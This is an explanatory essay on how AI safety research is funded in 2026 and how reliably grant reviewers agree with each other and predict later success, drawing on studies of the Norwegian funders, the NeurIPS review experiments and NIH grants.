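# How reliably can funders pick promising AI safety research under time pressure?

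## How does money reach AI safety research, and why are funders in a hurry?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It includes alignment research, which tries to make these systems pursue the goals people intended, as well as work on testing models for dangerous abilities and keeping control of models that nobody fully trusts. Large AI companies employ some of these researchers. Many of the others depend on grants, mostly from private donors, and a funder usually starts by reading a plan and guessing whether the work will produce anything useful.

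Grantmakers investigate proposals and recommend or decide grants. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026), who had done the job for two and a half years, guessed that 30 to 60 people worldwide do it full time in AI safety. He spent twenty minutes on the estimate and labels it low-confidence. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, donors gave the field about $9 million in 2017, and in 2025 one funder alone gave more than $400 million. Can so few people pick good research at that pace? Scientists have studied the general version of this question for decades, mostly with medical research grants, and much of what can be said about AI safety has to rely on that work.

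### Who pays

The biggest funder by a wide margin is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It is a large foundation with permanent staff, and it mostly spends the money of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. 80,000 Hours puts all philanthropic spending on AI safety up to mid-2026 at under $5 billion, and cites an estimate that Coefficient supplied well over half of the funding through 2024. (80,000 Hours gives careers advice and Coefficient is its main funder, which is worth remembering when it makes the case for more grantmakers.)

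Donors who don't want to hire staff can pool their money. At the Long-Term Future Fund, fund managers assess applications as they come in. Lightcone Commons uses a more elaborate process, in which evaluators vet the applications and funders who like the same project share its cost. No funder has to commit anything in advance. Lightcone Commons has finished one round.

Regranting gives individuals their own budgets, from which they can make grants without a committee. Manifund, an online funding platform, started a regranting programme in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does something similar. According to the blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes been one of its temporary grantmakers, SFF hires people from the field to look around for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. He described this in a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*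 (2026), a post by Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog), a managing director at Coefficient.

Governments also fund some of this research. Britain funds it through its AI Security Institute and its Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter under Muehlhauser's post, lists both as employers of AI safety grantmakers. AI companies give grants too, sometimes in kind. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its model-training service, to people doing safety research on models whose weights anyone can download.

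### Where the weeks go

Two smaller funders, Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures, ran a call for proposals in autumn 2026. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* described about $10 million in funding for work on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safer, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. The first form should take under an hour. A researcher who submitted it on the last day, 23 October, could expect a first reply within four weeks, by 20 November, and a final decision within eight, by 18 December, though the funders say the process may be much faster.

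Coefficient's calls for technical research have worked in a similar way. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, from 2025, asked for a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks and requested a full proposal only after that. The investigation that follows takes longer. Coefficient Giving's standing description of its process, which may predate its 2026 changes, gives one to three months for a typical investigation and four to six for complex or multi-year commitments. Applicants should expect to spend around 20 hours on the process.

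During those months the investigator tries to judge whether the project would matter if it went well, and whether these particular people can carry it out. Because applicants have an incentive to present their plans favorably, the investigator also talks to former colleagues and neutral experts. Formal cost-effectiveness estimates play a smaller part than in other areas of charity. According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety grantmakers rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar grants. The investigator then writes up the grant for a manager and senior leaders, who approve it or raise objections. After approval, even small grants require paperwork and payment. Jay K, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, points out that legal and operating costs rise with the number of grants, whatever their size, and that grants to individuals or across borders involve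 extra work.

Applications probably spend much of their time waiting. Even if an applicant spends twenty hours on a proposal and the investigator spends five times as long, the investigation takes two and a half weeks of work, while the application may stay open for three months. Hazell regularly saw proposals that looked good enough to fund sit in the queue too long or get rejected, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Pooled funds have had the same trouble. In the discussion of *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, one applicant had sent two emails over four months and still didn't know where the application stood. The fund apologised and said it had missed the emails. A funder can shorten the queue without learning less about each proposal, but shortening the investigation may make its decisions less accurate.

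### Coefficient speeds up

*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, by Coefficient Giving's head of grantmaking in those two fields, gives the funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). They rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. 80,000 Hours gives a figure of over $400 million for 2025, which also comes from Coefficient and probably includes AI policy grants that the $351 million leaves out. Both figures include funding for work other than research.

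A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the lead investigator. Coefficient has also shortened its investigations and dropped steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above its bar. In the case it highlights, it approved an initial $10 million 12 days after the first conversation. The grant helps Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient hand-picked this example, and its post gives no average approval time for comparison. The Fields Medal also makes Tsimerman's mathematical ability unusually easy to verify, though it is harder to check whether he will run a good institute.

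Spending can also grow without many more decisions if grants get bigger, and they have. Most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Three recent ones in the same post total about $300 million: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation under Geoffrey Irving, more than $70 million for the research lab Redwood Research, and $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. A good part of the billion therefore depends on a few judgments about teams with a track record. Speed is less dangerous in these cases, because such teams are much easier to judge in a hurry than an unknown applicant with an odd idea.

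### Little time left, and money on the way

The first reason Coefficient gives for all this is that transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, may arrive within the next few years. The post cites rapid progress in what models can do, the rise of AI agents that write code, the leading companies' revenue growth and its author's daily experience of using AI. Muehlhauser adds that many employees of those companies expect AI to take over AI research and development completely within a year or two. If transformative AI is two years away, a project that starts six months late loses a quarter of the time in which it could matter, compared with a fortieth if it is twenty years away.

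A slow funding decision can also prevent a project from starting. 80,000 Hours quotes Catherine Brewer of Coefficient on two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab and had other job offers. Seed funding let them start an organisation, and Brewer thinks a slower funder would probably have lost them. This is one case, described by the funder that made the grant, but it is plausible because good people are unlikely to stay available for three months.

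More money may come from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) examines what the listing could mean for charity. The company has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged stock worth an estimated $23 billion, which would draw roughly $53 billion more in company matching. The seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, $112 billion at the listing price, but those pledges are voluntary and revocable, according to the filing. Little of this money can move soon. The fund has no payout timetable, many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and restrictions on the founders' shares could last until November 2027.

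Forecasts of the yearly flow are rough. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects around $40 billion if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). These sums cover every cause, including global health and animal welfare, and nobody knows what share AI safety will get. The money could also disappear if AI companies lose most of their value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people with relevant knowledge how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One of them passed on a 10% estimate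 from Claude and would have guessed higher.

Coefficient Giving argues that money arriving in 2027 is a reason to hurry in 2026. Organisations need time to hire and expand, it says, so a dollar given today does more than a dollar given in two years, and a larger field will make better use of the later money. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, used the same reasoning on 30 November to explain why Coefficient is speeding up its giving to global health. This is a good reason to help organisations grow early, but a much weaker reason to decide on any one application in twelve days instead of eight weeks.

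### Are grantmakers really scarce?

Coefficient also moves quickly to save staff time, which it names as its main constraint. The less time each grant takes, the more grants each person can handle. Muehlhauser wrote publicly on 13 May 2026 that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but only a tiny number of advisers can find and check the projects. A new grantmaker at Coefficient would likely direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money usually sits in an account for another year.

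According to the post, much of this work isn't reading applications. Coefficient had closed one of its calls for proposals to free staff for active grantmaking, in which the grantmaker decides which organisation ought to exist and looks for a founder. This takes far more staff time per dollar than reviewing applications.

Abramovitch replied that there were roughly 28 AI safety workers for each grantmaker, assuming 50 grantmakers and about 1,400 workers, a figure he extrapolated from earlier counts. If an average organisation has ten people, that is about three organisations for each grantmaker. He added that many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments and need no grant, while established groups only need a renewal, and asked what he was missing.

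A Coefficient grantmaker who posts as cb replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that what matters is how many people could be doing safety work if somebody funded them, which the ratio doesn't measure. The grantmaker added that starting organisations is slow, as are some renewals, because grantmakers help with hiring and strategy. Abramovitch wasn't convinced. He wrote that if Coefficient has more money than good things to spend it on, perhaps some grantmakers should do the work themselves.

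His ratio of 28 to one leaves out everyone who gets a rejection. 80,000 Hours says a single call can bring in 500 proposals. Five people sharing such a call have 100 each to read, however many researchers the field employs. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of the reading load, and we can't conclude from it that grantmakers have time to spare.

Scott Alexander's objection is harder to answer. He named five organisations he thought could each absorb another $10 million, and asked how money could be stuck when SFF's temporary grantmakers find such places in a month or two. He argued that if quick, common-sense grantmaking works, Coefficient could do it too, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop. Muehlhauser replied that a group with a funding gap may be looking for donors other than Coefficient, may offer less per dollar than Coefficient requires, or may be waiting its turn. SFF's judges might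 also decide differently with more time and context. He added that, on his own team at least, most of the new staff time would probably go to strategy and to finding founders. His reply answers the question about Coefficient's hiring, but not whether SFF's quick judgments are any worse.

The hiring round complicates the claim of a shortage. Coefficient extended the deadline for lack of applications, then received more than 1,500, according to a rejection email that one candidate posted. Muehlhauser says Coefficient would rather leave posts empty than hire below its bar, partly because managers' time is scarce too. So the shortage is partly Coefficient's choice. That choice makes sense if a carefully selected grantmaker judges projects much better than an ordinary clever person with some knowledge of the field, but nobody in the thread offers evidence on that.

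Accounts from inside the organisation differ on how many good proposals it missed because it had too few staff. Hazell, who worked on policy, saw plausible proposals lost for this reason. Favaloro, who made technical grants there when it was still Open Philanthropy, agreed that staff capacity had held the work back, but was somewhat surprised by how few excellent, ready-to-fund technical projects his team was missing. They worked on different subjects and perhaps in different years, so both may be right. There is probably a shortage of people who can get new organisations started, but a shortage of people who can assess applications and decide on them is much less certain. Hazell's impression in June 2026 was that funders were already asking for less rigorous investigations than a year before.

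### Agreeing and being right

Everyone in that argument assumes that a grantmaker's judgment has some value. Testing this assumption means measuring both reliability and predictive validity, which are easy to confuse. Reliability is how consistently different reviewers, or repeated runs of the same process, judge the same proposal. Predictive validity is how well review scores forecast the research's later success.

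In an invented example, two panels of three reviewers score the same four proposals from 1 to 10. All four projects go ahead, some with money from elsewhere, and years later someone rates the worth of each on the same scale. A proposal's panel mean is the average of the scores it gets from one panel's reviewers, and the numbers are chosen so that both panels give each proposal the same mean.

| Proposal | Panel 1 scores | Panel 2 scores | Panel mean | Worth, years later |
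|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 9, 10 | 10, 10, 7 | 9 | 4 |
| B | 7, 7, 7 | 10, 3, 8 | 7 | 2 |
| C | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 9, 5 | 5 | 8 |
| D | 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 7 | 3 | 6 |

A common measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between proposals. An ICC of 0 means no agreement among reviewers, and 1 means full agreement. If V is the variance between proposals and E is the variance among reviewers scoring the same proposal, then ICC = V / (V + E).

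In panel 1 the reviewers hardly differ, and E averages 0.5. The four means have a variance of 6.67, but a third of E is subtracted from that to remove the reviewer noise left after averaging three scores, so V is 6.5. The ICC is 6.5 / 7, or 0.93. In panel 2 the reviewers disagree widely. E is 11, the same correction brings V down to 3, and the ICC is 3 / 14, or 0.21.

Suppose there is money for two projects. The funding line, the score or rank above which proposals get funded, falls between B and C. Both panels therefore pick A and B, but C and D turn out to be the most valuable. For each panel, the correlation between mean score and later worth is −0.6. Panel 1's reviewers agreed almost perfectly and still made exactly the wrong choice. Their funder might never find out. If it followed up only the funded projects, it would see that A scored higher than B and also turned out better, and would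 conclude that the reviewers had judged well.

Three competent reviewers can all be wrong in the same direction if they share a mistaken idea of which approach will work, and a fourth who shares it will only make them more confident. Panel 2's ranking, by contrast, depends heavily on who was on the panel, and three other reviewers might easily have put C first. More reviewers would make that ranking more stable, but not necessarily better. There are few AI safety grantmakers, and they rely on conversations with their peers when they decide, so when two of them like the same proposal, their agreement is weaker evidence of its quality if they had already discussed it.

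## How often do reviewers agree about the same proposal?

Panel 1 in the invented example had an ICC of 0.93 and panel 2 had 0.21. Agreement among real grant reviewers is much closer to panel 2's. Some of the best evidence comes from a Norwegian study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 134,991 reviews from four research funders, dating from 2013 to 2024. All the reviewers gave scores from 1 to 7. The team fixed its questions and methods in advance, which left it little room to search for a striking result.

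The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single reviewer's score is only 0.18 to 0.29. The headline ICCs of 0.50 to 0.65 are higher because they describe the average score of everyone who reviewed an application, which was 3.5 to 4.7 people on average, depending on the funder.

| Funder | Reviewers per application | ICC, one reviewer | ICC, average of all | Spread of scores | Typical deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
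| Norwegian Cancer Society | 4.7 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1.11 | 0.66 |
| Kavli Trust | 4.5 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Research Council of Norway | 3.5 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 1.08 | 0.56 |
| Foundation Dam | 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.54 |

The spread is the standard deviation of all the funder's scores. The last column gives the average distance, in points, between a review's score and the mean score for its application.

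An average is more reliable than one score because the reviewers' errors partly cancel out. If ICC₁ is the figure for one reviewer and k people score each proposal, the Spearman–Brown formula gives

ICC of the average = k × ICC₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC₁).

For the Cancer Society that is 4.68 × 0.29 / (1 + 3.68 × 0.29), or about 0.66, which matches the table apart from rounding. The formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, and averaging can't remove a mistake they all share.

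Older studies of single reviewers found similar figures. Hesselberg and colleagues cite 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund and 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation (NSF). AI safety funders should probably start from these single-reviewer figures, because one lead investigator and one approver now decide a typical grant at Coefficient. An investigator who has spent weeks talking to an applicant's former colleagues knows much more than someone who reads a document and fills in a form, but how much this helps two investigators agree is unknown.

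### How often would the decision change?

Testing whether other reviewers would have funded the same proposals requires a second round of review, because an ICC doesn't measure this. Cole, Cole and Simon (1981) had new reviewers evaluate 150 proposals that the NSF had already judged. They found that, in a large share of cases, funding depended on which reviewers a proposal happened to get.

The closest thing to such a test in AI comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which has twice given about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. These were finished papers, so reviewers could see results instead of guessing at them, which should make agreement easier. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that 166 papers completed the 2014 experiment. Both committees accepted 22 of them, both rejected 101, and they split on the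 other 43 (25.9%).

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment at the 2021 conference with 882 papers. The committees split on 203 of them, or 23.0%. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have split on 35.1%. The 882 include 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews, and these count automatically as agreement. Without them, the committees split on 26.6%, very close to the 2014 result. The conference had grown more than fivefold since 2014, but this doesn't seem to have made its reviewing less consistent.

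In 2021 the two committees disagreed on about a quarter of all papers, but the other committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that one committee had accepted. Random choice would have made that 77%, so the committees did better than chance, but a rerun would still have replaced about half the programme. The overall disagreement rate comes from the same 203 papers. It is lower because most papers get rejected, and two committees will often agree on a rejection even if neither has read very carefully.

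The committees agreed less when they chose fewer papers. They picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and only three were on both lists. If they had accepted every paper they marked as a near miss, about a third of the total, the share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected would have fallen to 42.7%. Selection for special presentations also depends on whether a paper will interest a broad audience, which is more a matter of taste than whether it is sound. Even so, an AI safety funder that picks ten proposals out of 500 should expect its list to depend heavily on who reviews them.

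After the 2021 conference, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior reviewers what the other committee had written and asked why the two committees had differed. They got answers for 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the reviewer said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45%, the reviewer stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Much of the inconsistency over borderline papers does little harm, since swapping one for another hardly changes the quality of the programme. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

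Grant funders can rarely afford a second panel, so researchers simulate one. Graves and colleagues (2011) used 2,705 proposals to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. According to LabOnline's *Winning research funding roulette can come down to chance*, 45 panels of seven to 13 members had scored the proposals, and each proposal's final score was the average of its panel members' scores. Graves and colleagues reran the competition many times, drawing new scores each time from the variation among panel members, and checked which proposals ended up above the funding line. Wang (2026) reports in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* that 59% of the 620 funded proposals fell below the line in some reruns, and only 9% of all proposals (about 240) were above it in every rerun.

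The 59% includes grants that lost in only a handful of reruns as well as grants that lost in half of them, so fewer than 59% of the winners would lose in any single rerun. However, the simulation could only use the existing panel members' opinions, and a different panel might have disagreed with all of them.

Results depend more on chance when panels are smaller. Wang also reports that Mayo and colleagues (2006) studied a competition as if only two reviewers had judged each proposal. Even the top-ranked proposal would have lost in 9 to 35% of cases, depending on which two reviewers judged it.

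*Applicants as reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, had the same 140 proposals judged in two ways in 2024. Its usual panel of eight experts chose 11. The applicants also reviewed each other's proposals, with about ten reviews per proposal, and chose ten. The two lists shared three proposals, while random picks would have shared fewer than one on average. When Butters and colleagues resampled the applicants' reviews, an average of about 5.5 of the ten winners won again in each rerun, and no proposal won every time.

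Experts and applicants may value different things, but three shared winners out of ten is about what one could expect from two noisy processes selecting for the same thing. If the applicants' review had been repeated, it would have picked only five or six of the same winners. The panel's choices must have been noisy too, since it gave each shortlisted proposal just two reviews before discussing the best ones.

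### Can agreement really be zero?

An experiment published in 2018, however, found no agreement between reviewers, either in their scores or in their written comments. It copied the review procedure of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, and had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications. The reviewers also didn't agree on how to turn a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. The estimated ICC for one reviewer was exactly zero, with a 95% interval reaching up to 0.14.

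A larger experiment found slightly more agreement. Forscher, Cox and colleagues, in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, asked 412 scientists to each review three of 48 NIH proposals, so each proposal got 21 to 30 reviews. The NIH eventually funded all 48, but for half of them the reviewers saw an earlier version that the NIH had turned down. The average of three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, and it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. By the Spearman–Brown formula, these figures correspond to an ICC of about 0.08 for one reviewer.

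Reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator. Three reviewers reached a reliability of about 0.3 on this criterion, perhaps because anyone can count publications and past grants. Forscher and colleagues point out that counting publications is reliable whether or not it is valid. Agreement was especially poor on a project's significance, where it would take 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. This is a problem for AI safety funders, who spend much of their effort asking whether a project would matter if it went well.

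These experiments found much less agreement than the Norwegian study partly because of range restriction, which here means measuring agreement only on proposals of similar quality. Reviewers can agree about which proposals are weak and still disagree about how to rank the rest. If a funder removes the weak proposals first, the variance between proposals shrinks while the variance among reviewers stays about the same, so the ICC falls even though the reviewers are as good as before.

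Statisticians used this argument to answer the 2018 result. In 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, they found an ICC of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. For 72 proposals to another biomedical programme, the figures were 0.37 and 0.64. When they kept only about the top two thirds, the standard estimate of the ICC dropped to zero for both sets. They also showed that with two or three reviewers per proposal, the usual calculation can return exactly zero even when the true ICC is higher.

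This is a good reply to the claim that the 2018 experiment proved grant review is random, but it may explain less than it appears to. The statisticians chose the "top" proposals by the same scores whose agreement they then measured. A proposal needs a good average to be in that group, so if one reviewer disliked it, another must have liked it a lot, which makes the reviewers look more opposed than they are. The 2018 experiment didn't have this problem because different reviewers had picked the applications earlier.

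Range restriction alone probably doesn't explain a drop in ICC from 0.34 to zero. Suppose that quality and reviewers' errors both follow bell curves, that one reviewer's ICC on all applications is 0.34, and that an earlier panel of three picked the top 18%, which is about the range the statisticians assign to those 25 applications. A new reviewer's ICC on the chosen applications should then be about 0.21, which is above the experiment's upper limit of 0.14. If the earlier panel had identified the best 18% without error, the ICC would be about 0.10. The calculation is rough, since real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, and 25 applications is a small sample.

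The 412-scientist experiment supports this. Its proposals had a fairly wide range of original NIH scores, from 1.4 to 5.7 on a scale where 1 is best and 9 is worst, but the ICC for a single reviewer was only 0.08. These reviewers worked alone and saw invented names instead of the applicants' real ones, so an applicant's reputation couldn't help them agree.

The full-range ICC of about 0.2 to 0.35 per reviewer is the right figure for sorting a whole pile of applications, but it is too optimistic for choosing among the finalists, because they resemble each other. A two-stage call of the kind Coefficient has run puts this harder comparison at the end. The statisticians fairly object to reading too much into this, because the NIH asks its reviewers to rate each application on a scale from exceptional to poor. The same reviewers might separate the finalists better if asked to compare only those.

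### The same scores can look good or bad

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from the choice of statistic. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) covers 24,897 proposals to a large European research programme, each with three reviewers. Scores lay a median of 5.4 points from the average for the same proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100, which the paper calls good agreement.

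A typical deviation of 5.4 points is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the proposals were. If nearly all of them scored between 80 and 95, it would be enough to reorder much of the list. In the Norwegian table, Foundation Dam's reviewers had the smallest typical deviation, 0.54 points, but also the lowest ICC. Their scores had the narrowest spread, so even small differences of opinion could change the order. Kavli's reviewers were almost twice as far apart but had the second-highest ICC, because Kavli's scores varied much more.

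Reviewers can also give a proposal similar scores but disagree about whether to fund it. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* compared pairs of reviewers who scored applications from 1.0 (best) to 5.0, with a hypothetical funding line at 2.0. The pairs agreed on whether to fund 81 to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35% of the top-scoring ones, even though their scores were further apart on the poorer applications. For example, two reviewers who give a proposal a 3 and a 4 would both reject it, while two who give it a 1.8 and a 2.1 would make opposite decisions.

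Most of the agreement on rejections arises because most papers get rejected. At NeurIPS in 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had an 85% chance of rejection by the other, and an accepted paper had a 49% chance of a second acceptance. If both committees had chosen papers at random with the same acceptance rate, those figures would have been 77% and 23%. The high rejection rate therefore partly explains why findings like this have led people to say that reviewers are good at spotting bad work and poor at spotting good work.

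Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model to about 6,000 review scores from the 2014 conference. After correcting for strict and lenient reviewers, they attributed about half of the remaining variation to the paper and half to the individual reviewer's opinion, which implies that two single reviewers' scores should correlate at 0.50. They say this is consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees, but that compares single reviewers with averages. The committees' scores were averages of about three reviews or more, and if the model were right, such averages should correlate at about 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 between averages of three reviews implies an ICC of about 0.29 for one reviewer, the same as at the Norwegian Cancer Society. The model may have overestimated agreement because reviewers on the same committee discussed the paper and influenced each other. If so, reviewing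 finished papers is hardly more consistent than reviewing proposals.

In the Norwegian study, Hesselberg and colleagues attribute 3.1% of the variation in disagreement to stable reviewer tendencies. Disagreement here means how far each review lies from the average for its application. The 3.1% is probably the most misleading number in the study, because readers could mistake it for the share of variation in scores that comes from strict and generous reviewers.

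The reviewers' share of the variation in disagreement can be very different from their share of the disagreement itself. Suppose that half of all reviewers always score one point too high, the other half always score one point too low, and every application gets two reviewers from each group. Each review then lies one point from the average. No reviewer deviates more than any other, so the reviewers' share of the variation in disagreement is zero, even though their habits cause all of the disagreement.

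In a more direct check, Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted every score for the reviewer's own habits. This reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%, so differences in strictness seem to matter little at these funders. They mattered much more in the Volkswagen trial, where consistent differences between reviewers made up 20.0% of the variation in scores and differences between proposals only 8.9%. The Volkswagen reviewers were applicants who scored four or five proposals each, so they had little chance to develop a common standard and some incentive to mark down their rivals. An AI safety fund whose managers each score dozens of applications could easily check which case it resembles by comparing the managers' average scores, as long as they didn't get very different kinds of application.

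### Is disagreement always a fault?

*Disagreements in peer review*, a blog post on research policy, argues that there are many reasons to expect reviewers to differ, and that low agreement doesn't by itself show a flawed process. Suppose an AI safety funder sends two reviewers a proposal for a new way to inspect a model's inner workings. One knows the mathematics and gives it an 8. The other knows how AI companies test their models, doubts that any of them would use the method, and gives it a 3. Both may be right about the part they understand. Replacing the second reviewer with another mathematician would have increased agreement but given the funder less information.

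In the Norwegian data, specialists disagreed about 15% more than general panel members did, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected them to agree more. This may be because specialists notice problems that informed people disagree about. But funders may also send them the most complicated applications, which would produce the same result even if expertise made no difference. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* compared pairs of reviewers and found that expertise had no effect on how often they agreed about funding.

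Cortes and Lawrence suggest a reason to be wary of too much agreement. Every review process makes mistakes, and it may be better for them to vary so that the same kind of work doesn't lose every time. This matters in a field with few funders. If they all underrate the same research direction, it may get no money, whereas a direction they disagree about will find a supporter.

Hesselberg and colleagues accept that some disagreement is useful, but only up to a point. They compare review to a thermometer, which one can still trust if two readings taken moments apart differ by 0.3 °C, but not if they differ by 3 °C, however good the reason. Both reviewers in the example above had sensible grounds for their scores, but the applicant's result still depended on whom the funder happened to ask. The project would have gone ahead if both reviewers had been mathematicians, but not if both had come from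 the testing side.

A funder can deal with part of this by giving every panel the same mix of expertise. If every proposal of this kind goes to one mathematician and one person who knows testing, the two will keep disagreeing and their ICC will stay low. But a second pair chosen in the same way may well reach the same overall judgment. The funder needs whole panels to agree with each other, and the ICC among individual reviewers can understate that agreement when panels are chosen this way.

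Reviewers sometimes disagree because one knows something that another doesn't. Some of the senior reviewers at NeurIPS reported that one committee had found a wrong proof or closely related earlier work that the other committee reviewing the same paper had missed. In such cases, the funder should share the missing fact with the other reviewers rather than average the scores. Other disagreement may come from tiredness, mood or the order in which reviewers read the applications, and sharing facts won't resolve it.

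The Norwegian data can't separate lasting differences of opinion from day-to-day variation in a reviewer's scoring, because they don't show how the same reviewer would have scored the same application on another day. If reviewers mostly repeat their own scores, the argument from expertise is strong, but if they don't, much of what looks like a difference in perspective is noise. Grantmakers could get a first idea of their own consistency by rescoring twenty of last year's applications before looking up what they had decided.

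## Do high scores pick the research that later succeeds?

A grantmaker who gave twenty old applications the same scores twice would be consistent, but could still be wrong about which projects would succeed. Checking this requires waiting to see how the projects turn out. Noise in the scores limits how well they can predict success. If a panel's average score has a reliability of 0.5, as at two of the Norwegian funders, its correlation with any later measure of success can't exceed √0.5, or about 0.71, even if the reviewers value exactly the right things. The correlations in real studies are much lower.

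Most of the evidence comes from the NIH, which requires grantees to name their grant in every paper it funded. Researchers can therefore link a proposal's score to the resulting papers and count how often other scientists cited them.

### Two verdicts from one dataset

The largest study, which two economists published in 2015, covers 137,215 standard NIH project grants from 1980 to 2008. Each application has a percentile score, roughly the percentage of applications that the committee rated at least as highly, so lower scores are better. The economists compared grants that the same committee judged in the same year, and adjusted for the applicants' publications, past grants, experience and institutions.

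A score one standard deviation worse, about ten percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents building on the work. The gap in papers was wider among the most cited, with 19% fewer in the top 1% of their year and 22% fewer in the top 0.1%. Before the economists adjusted for the applicants' records, the citation gap was about 20%, so most of it remained after the adjustment. Reviewers apparently learn something from a proposal that isn't on the applicant's CV.

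Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, took the same data and kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that range, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. Fang and colleagues also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen productive grant had a better score than a randomly chosen unproductive one. The AUC was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

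These results barely conflict, though they look like opposite verdicts on peer review. The average grant in the economists' data drew 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Before any adjustment, a score one standard deviation worse went with 54 fewer citations, or 18.6% of the average. Dividing 54 by 574 gives a correlation of about 0.09, and squaring that shows that scores explain just under 1% of the variation in citations. This is roughly the same 1% as before, and it is compatible with a 15% difference on average.

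A 15% difference should matter a lot to a funder with thousands of grants, but a funder with thirty will never notice it. These citation counts vary so much that each of two groups would need about 900 grants for a gap of 54 citations to be twice its standard error. An AI safety funder whose scores worked as well as the NIH's therefore couldn't confirm it from its own track record.

In both analyses, scores were most informative among the best-scored grants. Fang and colleagues found that grants with scores of 2 or better (the top 2%, or ten proposals in a call with 500) drew clearly more citations than the rest, while scores from 3 to 20 predicted citations very poorly. The economists found that grants near the very top produced about 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% than grants near the 10th percentile, enough to double the average number of such papers per grant. Between the 20th and 30th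 percentiles, the difference was 0.0004.

### Money and averages

High-scoring grants may do better partly because they get more money. *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (Lauer et al., 2015) followed 6,873 grants from the NIH's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Scores were barely better than chance at predicting which grants would lead to papers in the most-cited tenth for their topic and year (AUC 0.52). Better-scored grants produced somewhat more of these papers, but they also had bigger budgets, and the advantage disappeared when measured per million dollars. The economists' main comparison didn't adjust for budget, so their 15% probably partly reflects bigger budgets.

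*The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) found an apparently much stronger link between scores and citations in another biomedical programme, which funded 227 of 2,063 applications. Scores explained 44% of the variation in average citations across 21 groups, each made up of projects with the same score. Averaging removes most of the scatter between individual projects. The paper also compared individual projects with better and worse scores. That test (t = 2.66, with 218 degrees of freedom) implies that the split explains only about 3% of the variation, which is the relevant figure for someone choosing between two proposals.

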